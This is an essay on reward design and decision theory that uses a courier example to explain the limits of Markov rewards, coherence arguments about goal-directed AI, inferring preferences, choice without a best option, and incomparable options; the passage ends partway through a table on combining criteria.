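The example is adapted from Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, where it has two states, two actions in each and no couriers. Here the states are morning and afternoon, and the actions are bike and van. If the courier follows the same plan every day, and γ is the discount from one round to the next, her return is

(morning reward + γ × afternoon reward) / (1 − γ²)

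because each day counts γ² times as much as the day before, and 1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … = 1/(1 − γ²).

The employer wants the three acceptable policies to tie for best. Two of them, bike–bike and bike–van, differ only in the afternoon, so they tie only if the afternoon reward is the same for both vehicles. Bike–bike and van–bike differ only in the morning, so the morning reward must also be the same for both. The choice of vehicle then never affects her reward, so any Markov reward that makes the three acceptable policies exactly optimal also makes the fourth, van–van, optimal.

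If the employer only wants the three to beat the fourth, a reward of 1 for each bike round and 0 for each van round will do. With γ at 0.9, it gives the returns in the third column:

| Policy (morning–afternoon) | Acceptable? | Return if each bike round earns 1 | Return if the afternoon state records the morning's vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bike–bike | Yes | 10 | 4.74 |
| Bike–van | Yes | 5.26 | 4.74 |
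| Van–bike | Yes | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| Van–van | No | 0 | 0 |

This reward puts the double van day last, but it also gives van–bike a regret of 5.26, although the employer has no objection to it. Whatever numbers the employer chooses, the shortfalls of bike–van and van–bike relative to bike–bike add up to the shortfall of van–van, so the employer can only penalise the second van trip by penalising the first.

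As the last column shows, changing the description of the state solves the problem without changing the employer's wishes or the courier's options. If the afternoon state records which vehicle she took in the morning, the employer can pay 1 for every afternoon round except a second van trip. The three acceptable policies then tie exactly.

Suppose the van also needs a run every day to maintain its battery, so the employer wants exactly one bike round and one van round. Without the record, this is impossible even in the weaker sense. The returns of bike–van and van–bike always have the same total as the returns of bike–bike and van–van, so the first two can't both be higher than the last two. Abel and colleagues prove that the designer cannot fix this by choosing a different discount factor or different transition probabilities.

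They use three notions of what a task can be:

- A set of acceptable policies. In the strict version, they must all tie for best. In the looser version, they may differ as long as each beats every unacceptable policy.
- A partial ordering of policies, which might mark some as great, some as good and some as forbidden, and leave the rest unranked.
- A partial ordering of trajectories, which are runs of a fixed number of steps. It could express a task such as reaching the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a halfway point within twenty.

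All three can convey more than naming only the best policy does. In a grid with a goal square and a fire square, for example, naming the quickest route to the goal doesn't specify whether it is worse to walk into the fire or to stand still forever.

Abel and colleagues' main theorem is that, for each of the three notions, there are tasks that no Markov reward can express in a given environment. Some of these failures are harmless. Suppose a designer wants an agent in a grid always to move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. A policy that moves east along the starting row and north everywhere else never leaves that row, so it behaves just like one that always moves east. The two earn the same return under any reward, so no reward can separate them. The bike and van case matters more, because a double van day is different from the others.

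A designer can find out fairly quickly whether a suitable reward exists. A policy's return weights each reward by how often and how soon the policy earns it, so the designer's demands become linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method, can then find the largest margin by which the acceptable policies beat the others. If that margin is zero, as it is for the employer's strict demand, no suitable reward exists. The method needs to check only the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Any policy that isn't optimal can become optimal through a series of single-state changes that each improve it, so if an unacceptable policy beat the acceptable ones, one of the checked policies would also beat an acceptable one. The computing time grows manageably with the size of the problem, but only if the rewards can be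 any numbers. If they have to come from a short list, the problem becomes NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case.

Abel and colleagues prove that even when a task can be expressed by some reward in each of several environments, there may be no single reward that expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will end up in may therefore have no reward that is sure to express the task.

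One experiment estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the policies within a set became less alike. People don't choose their goals at random, so these shares are weak evidence of how often a real task would have no suitable reward.

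A second experiment used the grid with the fire. The agent slips sideways 35 per cent of the time, and the designer accepts only two very cautious policies. Under both, an agent next to the fire makes a move that cannot land it in the fire and relies on slips to make progress. A standard learning algorithm soon found one of the two policies when given a reward computed for this task, but with the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on policies that on average did not quite match either.

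A Markov reward can make almost any fixed policy optimal. The designer gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent does what the policy prescribes in its current state and 0 otherwise, so any departure that shows in the agent's behavior lowers the return. But the designer can't always prevent other policies from also being optimal, or control how the reward ranks the suboptimal ones.

### The conditions behind a Markov reward

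Many reinforcement learning researchers accept Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis*, which holds that all goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a numerical reward that the agent receives. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) sets out the exact conditions a goal must meet for this to be true.

The argument starts from preferences over histories, where a history is the full sequence of what the agent observed and did, and over lotteries between histories. If these preferences satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), some utility function u over histories represents them. We can then define the reward for each step as the amount by which it raises u. When we add up these rewards, the intermediate utilities cancel, as with potential-based bonuses, leaving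 the utility of the final history minus that of the starting one. Maximising the sum is therefore the same as maximising u. However, working out a single reward may require the whole history up to that point. For example, the employer must remember what happened in the morning to reward an afternoon van trip correctly.

For a reward that looks only at the latest step, Bowling and colleagues need a fifth condition, which they call *temporal γ-indifference*. Take two possible futures, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The condition requires that

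u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × (u(A) − u(B))

where γ(t) is a number between 0 and 1 that may depend on t but not on A or B. In words, a step may make everything after it matter less, but it must shrink all later differences in the same proportion and can never change which future is better. If γ(t) is 1, there is a neat equivalent in terms of lotteries. Suppose a coin will decide between A and B, and step t has to come before one of them. The agent must not care which of the two gets the extra step, even if it much prefers A to B.

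Their Markov Reward Theorem says that preferences satisfy all five conditions if and only if there is a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t), both depending only on the step, such that

u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

for every history h. The formula follows quickly from the fifth condition. Let B be no future at all, with a utility of 0. Then u(t, then A) − u(t) = γ(t) × u(A), so the reward for a step is simply the utility of that step alone.

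The employer who wants one bike round and one van round breaks the condition. If a mixed day has a utility of 1 and any other day has 0, a van afternoon is better than a bike afternoon by 1 after a bike morning, but worse by 1 after a van morning. The condition requires each difference to equal the same number, u(van afternoon) − u(bike afternoon), multiplied by a factor that can't be negative, so that number would have to be both positive and negative.

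Bowling and colleagues allow the discount to vary from step to step, whereas the earlier proof assumed a single discount factor. This helps the employer who only forbids a second van trip. He can give a reward of 1 for a bike round and 0 for a van round, with a discount of 0 after a bike round and 1 after a van round. A courier then scores 1 if she ever takes the bike and 0 if she never does, so the three acceptable policies tie and the fourth scores lower. But nothing after the first bike round counts, so a courier who cycled on Monday morning and then made two van trips every day for the rest of the year would also score 1.

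An agent's attitude to risk can also make its objective impossible to express as a Markov reward. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. Suppose it dislikes variation and scores each plan by the mean total minus λ times the variance. Always taking the 1 gives totals of 1 and 2 with equal probability, for a mean of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25. Taking the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1. The second plan is better when λ is above 2, but the agent can follow it only if it remembers the first number, and maximising a Markov reward never requires such a memory. Recording the first number in the state would make this plan expressible but not the agent's whole objective, because the objective also violates independence. With λ at 4, the agent prefers a sure 2 to a sure 1, but if a coin toss will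 replace whichever prize it chooses with a 1 half the time, it prefers to choose the 1.

The relevant history may also be the designer's rather than the agent's. Bowling and colleagues prove a version of the theorem in which the designer observes things the agent doesn't and bases the agent's rewards on those observations. For example, an employer with a logbook can give correct rewards to a courier who forgets each morning's events by noon, although the courier may struggle to see why the same van trip earns different rewards on different days.

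Any designer who writes down a Markov reward accepts all five conditions, knowingly or not. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) urge designers to ask whether that is appropriate for their goal. Completeness, one of the five, requires either a preference between a walk on the beach and eating breakfast or exact indifference between them.

### When the whole history counts

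If the objective can depend on the whole history in any way, these limits disappear, but it also becomes much harder to use the objective to show that any choice is a mistake.

A trader starts with an apple. She pays a penny to swap it for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. If outcomes are just what she holds at the end, refusing every trade would have been better, because she would still have an apple and three more pennies. This is true however she ranks the three foods, as long as she likes money. Her preferences also seem circular, which would violate transitivity.

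Now suppose that the value of each good depends on when she has it. A banana at time 1, a carrot at time 2 and an apple at time 3 are each worth 2 pennies to her, and any other good at those times is worth nothing. If she makes all three trades, she pays 3 pennies for 6 pennies' worth of enjoyment, a net gain of 3. If she refuses them all, she pays nothing and gains 2 from the apple at time 3. Stopping after the first trade gains 1, and stopping after the second gains 2. Making all three trades is now her best option, and her preferences are not circular, because a banana at time 1 and a banana at time 2 are different outcomes.

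Redescribing an outcome so that a choice counts as optimal is sometimes legitimate. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who flies to Paris and back. The traveller ends up at home with less money, yet nobody thinks the airline has exploited a flaw in her preferences.

The same move can make any behaviour optimal. According to arguments for expected utility, an agent that departs from it must be following a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better. Some writers on AI concluded that advanced systems will avoid such strategies and will therefore be *goal-directed*, meaning that they consistently do what makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this doesn't follow. For any policy, we can define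 a utility that is 1 whenever the agent takes the action the policy would take given the history so far, and 0 otherwise. The policy maximises this utility. Even a robot that only twitches therefore maximises expected utility under some utility function, and no trade can leave it worse off by that standard.

Rewarding an agent with 1 for each action that matches a policy, and 0 for any other action, can fail to make that policy optimal if a run can end early. Suppose the policy is to press a stop button immediately. Pressing it earns 1 and ends the run, while not pressing it earns 0 but might leave ten more steps in which to follow the policy and earn 10. The policy would then no longer be optimal. This can be fixed by giving no further reward after the first departure from the policy, or by assigning a utility of 1 to a complete history that matches the policy throughout and 0 to any other.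 Either way, the utility function restates the agent's behaviour, so an observer can't learn anything from it that the behaviour doesn't already show.

### Which differences may count

Most replies to Shah accept the construction but restrict the utility function. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* grants that his argument is technically sound but focuses on when it is a good idea to model something as a utility maximiser. A natural test is whether the model makes behaviour simpler to predict. Someone who knows only that a strong chess program is trying to win can predict the results of thousands of games against weaker players without being able to predict the moves. Saying that the twitching robot wants to twitch exactly as it does is no simpler than describing the twitches.

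There is also a physical limit on how arbitrary a machine's behaviour can be. If a robot sees one of ten things at every step, it faces 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of observations in a hundred steps, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No machine could store a separate, arbitrary instruction for each sequence, so real machines have to follow shorter rules. Those rules need not be goals. For example, a motor controlled by a random number generator is simple to build but isn't trying to achieve anything.

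The utility function could instead depend only on results, such as the goods and money that the trader holds at the end. Her round trip then counts as a loss again. Critics of Shah's post defend this restriction because, if developers reward systems for results, training will tend to weed out strategies that lose money by trading in circles. I find no flaw in that argument, but it depends on how people happen to train AI systems, which the mathematics of expected utility does not specify. The restriction also means that the double van day cannot count as suboptimal, since both vehicles are in the depot by evening and the objective depends only on the final state.

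Grace holds that an agent's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an outsider can invent preferences that fit its behaviour. Distinguishing goods by date therefore makes the trader's choices coherent only if she cares about the dates.

Philosophers had a version of this dispute well before it reached AI. John Broome discusses it in *Can a Humean Be Moderate?* (1993), using the example of a man called Maurice. Maurice chooses Rome over a mountaineering trip because mountaineering frightens him. He chooses staying at home over Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he chooses the mountaineering trip over staying at home because staying at home would be cowardly. His preferences are circular unless staying at home after turning down the mountaineering trip is a different outcome from staying at home when the trip wasn't offered.

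Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is a plausible reason for a preference, so Maurice may count his extra outcome as different. The trader may not do the same unless something about the dates, such as when she gets hungry, gives her a reason to care. Applying this rule requires someone to judge which preferences are rational. Broome uses this point against moderate followers of David Hume, who hold that reason requires preferences to be consistent but does not restrict their content. If he is right, requiring consistency alone does not rule anything out.

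James Dreier, in *Rational Preference* (1996), is more sympathetic to the Humean side but agrees that fine distinctions threaten to make the conditions trivial. He also thinks it misleading to read decision theory as advice to maximise expected utility, because someone who breaks the conditions has no utility function to maximise and someone who satisfies them is already maximising one. The useful advice is therefore to attend to the conditions, but following it still requires knowing which outcomes count as the same.

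A Humean can describe outcomes according to the agent's own concerns, which can be partly inferred from her behaviour. Suppose the offers to the trader arrive one step late. If she has the dated tastes described above, she will refuse to pay for a banana at time 2, when it is worth nothing to her, whereas if her preferences really are cyclic, she will pay as before. An observer determined to excuse her could explain the payment by inventing new dated tastes, but would have to add more with every new test.

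### Telling a goal from a mistake

A fixed description of outcomes isn't enough to tell which choices are mistakes by the agent's own standards. In *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (2018), Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann treat behaviour as the result of a reward function, which represents what the agent wants, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy. Both are unknown to an observer, who sees only the policy.

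Suppose the courier takes the van on both rounds every day. Here are three explanations:

- She wants to take the van and plans perfectly.
- She wants to take the bike and plans perfectly badly, always choosing what is worst by her own standards.
- She wants nothing in particular and would do the same whatever she wanted.

Her regret is zero under the first explanation, as large as possible under the second, and zero under the third, where every option ties. All three predict the same behaviour in every situation, so no amount of observation or testing can tell them apart. A friend might say that she would like to keep to the rule but is too tired to cycle after lunch, and that explanation fits her behaviour equally well.

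Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations need not pick out the friend's explanation, even though it is far more believable. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that states it. A program that states the true goal and the true planner can also compute the policy, so describing the policy takes hardly any more code than the true explanation does. A short, fixed addition, such as "she wants to do exactly this and plans perfectly", then turns the description of the policy into one of the three explanations above. Each of them is therefore at most slightly more complex than the true explanation, and may well be simpler, because it doesn't have to separate what the courier wants from the effects of her tiredness.

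This also limits the simplicity test for goals. Describing a chess program in terms of winning may be simpler than listing its moves. But "it wants to win and plans well" is hardly simpler than "it wants to lose and always does the opposite of what would help".

Assumptions about how an agent errs can settle which option it values more. An agent that loads the van 81 per cent of the time, and delivers at once otherwise, values loading more if serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. If serious mistakes are more common, it values delivering at once more. Hardly anyone would believe the second assumption about a person, but that judgement comes from what people already know about one another, not from the 81 per cent figure. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring what people want requires normative assumptions, which behaviour cannot supply.

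*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (Shah et al., 2019) later tested how well a program could infer rewards by learning the planner from data. This still required assuming either that the program knows the true reward in some tasks or that the agent is close to optimal. For simulated agents with systematic biases such as short-sightedness, learning the planner sometimes recovered the reward better than assuming the wrong bias did. But the learned planner was only an approximation, and using it in place of an exact one lost far more accuracy than learning the bias gained.

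## When no option is best

An observer who knew exactly what the courier wants might still be unable to name her best choice, because her objective can fail to single out one option. This can happen in four ways, which differ in whether any option is optimal (ranked at least as high as every other) or at least maximal (no other option is strictly preferred to it).

| Failure | Example | Optimal options | Maximal options |
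|---|---|---|---|
| Tie | Two routes share the top score | Several | Several |
| No maximum | Choose any number below 1, the higher the better | None | None |
| Cycle | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A | None | None |
| Incomparability | Fast and Safe, if only dominance counts | None | Several |

### Ties

Some objectives produce ties because they reward only meeting a threshold. Suppose the courier's employer needs a speed of at least 4 and cares about nothing else. Fast, Middle and Detour all meet the threshold, so all three are optimal.

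Uncertainty can break these ties. Suppose a courier has to deliver a parcel by noon, and her risk of being late is 1 in 10 if she allows one hour, 1 in 100 if she allows two and 1 in 1,000 if she allows three. If arriving on time is worth 1 and arriving late is worth 0, her expected utility is the probability of arriving on time. Allowing three hours is then better than allowing two, and an objective that looked easy to satisfy favours ever more caution. She can avoid this by accepting any plan with at least a 99 per cent chance of success, a rule that economists call satisficing. Two hours and three hours are then both good enough, although three still has the higher expected utility.

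Picking either of two tied options is harmless in a single decision, but a long series of such picks can end badly. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, describe Fred, who must say "0" or "1" on infinitely many occasions and wins a big prize if he says "1" infinitely often. No single answer affects whether he wins, so every occasion is a tie. But if he happens to say "0" every time, he gets nothing.

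This couldn't happen with ten occasions and a prize for saying "1" at least once, because after nine zeros Fred would strictly prefer to say "1" on the tenth. In the infinite version, he never reaches an occasion where his answer matters. Arntzenius and colleagues hold that he has been irrational only if he could have formed an intention to keep saying "1" and didn't.

### No maximum

Suppose someone may choose any number below 1 and wants the highest she can get. Whatever number x she chooses, (x + 1)/2 is higher and still below 1, so every option has a better alternative. Regret in the usual sense is undefined because no attainable score is best, but we can still measure how far a choice falls short of 1. If she chooses 0.999, no other choice would have raised her score by as much as 0.001.

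Arntzenius and colleagues imagine that God offers someone a life of any finite length she chooses. If the value of extra years levels off towards a ceiling, she can come very close to it by choosing a very large number. If every year is worth as much as the last, there is no ceiling, and we can say only that asking for two years is better than asking for one, three is better than two, and so on.

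Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) quotes a puzzle that the philosopher John Pollock published in 1983. Fine wine normally improves for a while and then goes bad, but EverBetter Wine keeps improving forever. When should its owner drink it? On any day, she would get a better drink by waiting another day, but if she always waits, she never drinks it.

Discounting can restore a maximum. Suppose the wine's quality after t years is t, and each year of delay multiplies its value to the owner by 0.9. Its value is then t × 0.9ᵗ, which rises to about 3.49 after nine years, stays there at ten, and then falls, so years nine and ten are both optimal. But if the quality doubles every year, each year of waiting multiplies the value by 2 × 0.9 = 1.8, and again there is no best time to drink.

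Settling for "good enough" doesn't always help. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses an agent who can produce more value the longer they wait. If producing some amount now would be good enough, so would waiting, because the agent could then produce even more. Waiting is therefore good enough at every moment, even if the agent never produces anything. The encyclopedia suggests that the only way out is probably to judge the rules an agent could follow over time instead of each act. Judged as a rule, never producing anything clearly isn't good enough.

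A series of apparently good choices can even be a dominated strategy. In another puzzle from Arntzenius and colleagues, God offers a man in Purgatory two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. As he leaves Hell, God offers him two more days in Heaven if he first spends another day in Hell, and he accepts for the same reason. This goes on forever, so he spends every day in Hell. If he had refused the first deal, he would have spent every day in Purgatory.

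His mistake is to judge each deal without considering which later deals he will accept. Arntzenius and colleagues therefore add a harder puzzle in which the agent doesn't make this mistake. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and lets Eve take as many as she likes, but she has to leave the Garden of Eden if she takes infinitely many. She cares most about staying and, after that, about eating as much apple as possible. If she takes only finitely many other pieces, adding piece 1 gives her more apple and she can still stay. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave anyway, and piece 1 still gives her more apple. The same reasoning applies to every piece, so if she follows it she takes them all and has to leave, although by her own priorities she would have done better to take none.

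When Eve chooses all her pieces at once, the reasoning is invalid. If there were finitely many possible selections, one would be best, and it would have to include every piece that would improve any selection it was added to. With infinitely many selections, there may be no best one, so she isn't required to take a piece just because adding it would improve whatever else she chose.

When she chooses one piece at a time, the outcome depends on whether she can bind herself to a plan. If she can, she might commit to taking only the first million pieces. If she can't, and she is sure that taking a piece won't affect what she does later, she has a good reason to take each one. Arntzenius and colleagues accept that she would then be rational at every step and still lose her place in the Garden. The binding also has to be extremely reliable. If she had even a one in ten million chance of giving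 in at each later piece, independently of the others, she would take infinitely many pieces with probability 1.

They conclude that an agent like this suffers because she cannot bind herself, and they don't count that inability as irrational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, argues against using this conclusion to defend the standard theory. He holds that the claim that such disasters don't count against a decision rule has surprising implications for other debates in decision theory, and that we should reject it. The dispute is about whether a rule has to recommend the right choice at each moment or has to serve the agent who follows it well.

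Pollock argues in *Against Optimality* that outside toy problems there is no well-defined optimal plan. In his example, an office robot has to deliver a document to one of two offices. Suppose delivery to office 1 is worth 5 and delivery to office 2 is worth 4. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging the battery might be worth 7, which beats delivering to office 1 alone. But delivering to office 1 and then recharging would be worth 8, and adding another errand to the office 2 plan could beat that. Pollock's conclusion goes too far if the robot's day has room for only finitely many errands, because some complete plan for the day is then at least as good as every other. The example does show that it makes little sense to call a partial plan suboptimal because a longer plan scores higher.

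### Cycles

*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* compares Eve's position to having intransitive preferences, because each step is an improvement but the end is worse than the beginning. Preferences can form a cycle with only three options. Suppose the courier is choosing a van and scores each one on three criteria. The scores come from *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (Cailloux and Destercke, 2017).

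| Van | Speed | Safety | Quietness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Green | 0 | 1 | 2 |

She decides to prefer whichever van wins on more criteria. Red beats Blue on speed and quietness, Blue beats Green on speed and safety, and Green beats Red on safety and quietness. Every van loses to another, so none is even maximal. If she compares two vans and then compares the winner with the third, the result depends on the order. She ends up with Green if she starts with Red and Blue, Red if she starts with Blue and Green, and Blue if she starts with Green and Red.

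A cycle can also arise from differences too small to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's example of a man attached to a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up increases an electric current by an amount he can't feel and earns him $10,000, but he can never go back down. He prefers each setting to the one below it. At setting 1,000 he would have $10 million and be in excruciating pain, so he also prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000.

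The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble with the vans isn't peculiar to counting criteria. He was concerned with combining the preferences of individuals, and Endriss and Grandi (2016), in *Graph Aggregation*, state his theorem in those terms, but it applies equally well if each ranking comes from a criterion. Suppose there are at least three options and a finite number of criteria, and we want a rule that turns the separate rankings into one overall ranking. We might ask for five things:

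- The rule works whatever order each criterion puts the options in.
- The overall ranking is always complete and transitive.
- If every criterion ranks x above y, so does the overall ranking. This is the Pareto principle.
- The overall order of x and y depends only on how each criterion ranks x against y. This is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No single criterion always gets its way when it ranks one option strictly above another.

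Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all five conditions. Counting criteria violates transitivity, and dominance violates completeness because it leaves Fast and Safe unranked. Eve gives staying in the Garden strict priority over eating the apple, which meets the other conditions but means that one criterion always overrides the other.

If all the criteria are scored on a common scale, we can add up the scores, but this violates independence. The vans each total 3, so they tie. Now suppose Red's speed score rises from 2 to 3. Red was already the fastest van, so no criterion's ranking changes, but its total rises to 4 and it becomes the best van. Independence doesn't allow Red to go from tying with Blue to beating it when every criterion still ranks the two as before. The sum compares two vans by their own scores alone, and it violates independence only because it uses the sizes of the differences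 as well as the rankings.

Adding scores on a common scale only makes sense, though, if a point is worth the same on every criterion. If someone multiplied all the original speed scores by 10, Red would win with 21 points against 12 for Blue and 3 for Green, although the vans would be no different. The total therefore depends on how much each criterion counts relative to the others, which the separate rankings don't show.

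A veto can remove the cycle without adding up scores. Cailloux and Destercke describe a rule under which one option is at least as good as another if it does at least as well on two of the three criteria and isn't behind by 2 or more points on any. Red is better than Blue on two criteria but 2 points behind on safety, so the veto blocks the comparison. It also blocks the comparisons of Blue with Green and Green with Red. This removes the cycle, but the courier can no longer compare any of the vans.

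### The small-improvement test

Fast, Middle and Safe are also incomparable if the courier prefers one route to another only when the first dominates the second. An agent might choose either of two options whether it is unable to compare them or indifferent between them, so we can't tell which from that choice alone.

The small-improvement test distinguishes indifference from a *preferential gap*. If someone is indifferent between two pots that each hold $10, adding a dollar to one makes her prefer it. But she may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album, and still have none when the egg comes with an extra dollar. She then has a preferential gap between the egg and the album. If she were indifferent between them, transitivity would require her to prefer the egg with the dollar to the album, because she prefers it to the egg alone.

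The courier's routes give the same result. Raising Fast's safety score from 1 to 2 makes it a better route, but it still doesn't dominate Safe. But if Fast's safety score rose to 10, it would dominate both Middle and Safe.

The test can fail if a person overlooks the dollar or, like Quinn's man, doesn't notice a small difference. Cailloux and Destercke mention a different test, which Danan and Ziegelmeyer proposed in 2006. It counts two options as incomparable if the person would pay a small price to postpone the decision, because an indifferent person has nothing to gain by waiting. But someone with complete preferences might also pay to wait if she expected to learn more, so this test works best when there is nothing left to find out.

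Experiments suggest that people often lack a settled preference. Cailloux and Destercke report one that compared two programmes for a polluted beach, a full clean-up costing $750,000 a year and a partial one costing $250,000. When 104 people chose directly, 48 per cent preferred the full clean-up. Another 170 people instead filled in a missing figure to make the two programmes equally good, and their answers implied that only 12 per cent preferred the full clean-up. Random error would be unlikely to produce so large a difference in the direction the researchers had predicted. However, people could still have a complete preference that one way of asking distorts.

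### On a par, or only vague?

Philosophers disagree about what such a gap amounts to. The philosopher Ruth Chang argued in *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) that two options can be *on a par*, or, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also puts it, "in the same league". She compares Mozart with Michelangelo, but her argument works in the same way for the egg and the album:

1. Neither the egg nor the album is better than the other.
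2. They aren't equally good, because the egg with a dollar is better than the egg but not better than the album.
3. They are still comparable. Imagine a badly damaged egg that is clearly worse than the album, and repair it in tiny steps until it is perfect. No single step is big enough to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one.
4. Some relation other than better, worse and equal must therefore hold between them.

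Step 3 is the easiest to doubt. It resembles the claim that removing one grain of sand from a heap always leaves a heap. Applied repeatedly, that claim implies that a single grain is a heap.

John Broome defended a rival view in *Is Incommensurability Vagueness?* (1997). He thinks it is vague which option is better, just as it can be vague whether a man is bald. To apply his argument here, imagine a row of eggs, each slightly better than the last, that runs from one clearly worse than the album to one clearly better:

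1. Suppose that for some eggs in the middle, it is false that the egg is better than the album and also false that the album is better. This would have to be so if they were on a par.
2. No single small improvement marks the exact point at which the eggs become better than the album. For some eggs near that point, it is therefore neither true nor false that the egg is better, though it is still false that the album is better.
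3. If it is false that the album is better, and not false that the egg is better, then the egg is better. Broome calls this the collapsing principle.
4. The eggs in step 2 are therefore better than the album, which contradicts the claim that this is neither true nor false.

Broome rejects step 1. If he is right, it is neither true nor false that a given middle egg is better than the album, so Chang can't start from the claim that neither is better.

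A defender of parity can instead reject the collapsing principle. An egg near the top of the middle range might be on the borderline between being on a par with the album and being better than it. The album isn't better than the egg in either case, but that doesn't show whether the egg is better or the two are on a par. Chang also argues that vagueness is a poor account of hard choices. People can decide arbitrarily whether a borderline man counts as bald, but choosing a career that way seems to leave something unresolved. This is weaker evidence, since the choice of career may feel different only because more depends on it.

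The dispute can affect what an agent should do. Suppose the courier has a vague exchange rate between speed and safety. Fast beats Middle if a point of safety is worth less than 1.25 points of speed, and Safe beats Middle if it is worth more than 0.8. Fast or Safe therefore beats Middle at every possible rate, so she can rule Middle out without settling the rate. If the routes are on a par and there is no such rate, this argument against Middle fails.

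### Why something is always maximal

Sen's weaker standard, maximality, is useful here because a finite set of options always contains a maximal one as long as the agent's preferences have no cycles. She can find one by starting with any route and repeatedly moving to one she prefers, until she prefers no other route to the one she has. She never returns to a route she has left, because that would complete a cycle, so with four routes she stops after at most three moves. Starting from Detour, for example, one move takes her to Middle, which no other route dominates.

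Both conditions are necessary. She would go round in a circle with the three vans, and she would keep moving up forever with the numbers below 1. The route where she stops isn't necessarily optimal, because she may be unable to compare it with another route, as with Middle and Fast.

Her preferences don't even have to be transitive. Gerasimou (2012), in *Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice*, restates Schwartz's 1976 result that an agent's choices fit the rule "take any maximal option", under some preferences without cycles, exactly when they meet three conditions. The agent always finds something acceptable. An option that is acceptable in a large set is acceptable in any smaller set that contains it. An option that is acceptable in each of several sets is acceptable in the merged set.

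Maximising a single complete ranking requires more. If an agent ever accepts one option while rejecting another, it must never accept the rejected option when the first is available. The courier breaks this condition. She may take Fast but not Detour when all four routes are open, because Middle dominates Detour. She may take either when roadworks close Middle. If she were indifferent between Fast and Detour, Detour would be acceptable whenever Fast was. An observer who knew which routes she finds acceptable in each case could therefore tell, without offering her a dollar, that she has a gap rather than a tie.

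### Picking, keeping, deferring and randomising

Picking arbitrarily is a sensible response to a tie. A donkey between two equally good bales of hay does better to eat either than to starve. Picking any maximal option is also reasonable, although several such picks in a row can leave an agent worse off than it needed to be. With a cycle or no maximum, there is always something better than whatever the agent picks, but some picks are still much worse than others. For example, someone who wants the largest possible number below 1 has no good reason to choose 0.2 when they could choose 0.9.

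An option that people would never take may still affect what they choose. In the attraction effect, people offered two hard-to-compare options become more likely to choose one of them when a third option appears that is worse than that one but not worse than the other. Gerasimou explains this with a rule under which people choose an option only if no available option is better and at least one is worse. With all four routes open, only Middle qualifies, because it is better than Detour. If Detour closes, none of the three remaining routes is better than another, and all three become acceptable again. The courier still takes a maximal route, but anyone who can add a useless route to her list can influence which one she takes.

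An agent who keeps the status quo stays with the current option unless they prefer another. This works well enough with incomparable options, though the result depends on where the agent starts. Of two couriers with the same preferences, one could drive Fast and the other Safe for years, with no reason to switch. With Quinn's device, the man who follows this rule and looks only one setting ahead will go to 1,000, because he always prefers the next setting to the current one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Andreou's proposal that people can judge some outcomes in a loop acceptable and others unacceptable, independently of their preferences between pairs. The man could then choose an acceptable setting in advance and stop there, if he can keep to his plan.

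Deferring a decision is different from keeping the status quo, as Gerasimou illustrates with insurance. Someone who already holds one of two policies and keeps it has chosen a policy, but someone who has neither and puts off choosing remains uninsured, which may be worse than having either. Deferring makes sense if more information is on the way or if further thought might help compare the options. But if the owner of EverBetter Wine puts off opening it every day, they never drink it, which is the worst possible outcome.

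Randomising does no harm in a tie, but it can't create a maximum where there is none. Any random choice among numbers below 1 has an average below 1, so some fixed number below 1 is higher than that average. Randomising works better with the three vans because, if the courier gives each a one-in-three chance, the van she draws is as likely to beat any particular van as to lose to it. No van then has an advantage over the draw, although if she draws Red, she will still prefer Green.

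## Combining several criteria into one score

An agent that can't say which of several undominated options is best can combine each option's scores on the separate criteria into one score and pick the option with the highest. Researchers call this *scalarisation*. The courier could combine speed and safety in many ways, and the rule she uses determines which routes can ever rank first.

### Three rules for four routes

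The most common rule is a weighted sum. If speed has weight w, between 0 and 1, and safety has weight 1 − w, the route Fast scores 10w + (1 − w) = 1 + 9w. The table also shows the worst-criterion rule, which uses only the lower of a route's two scores, and a rule that multiplies the two scores.

| Route | Speed | Safety | Weighted sum | Worst criterion | Product |
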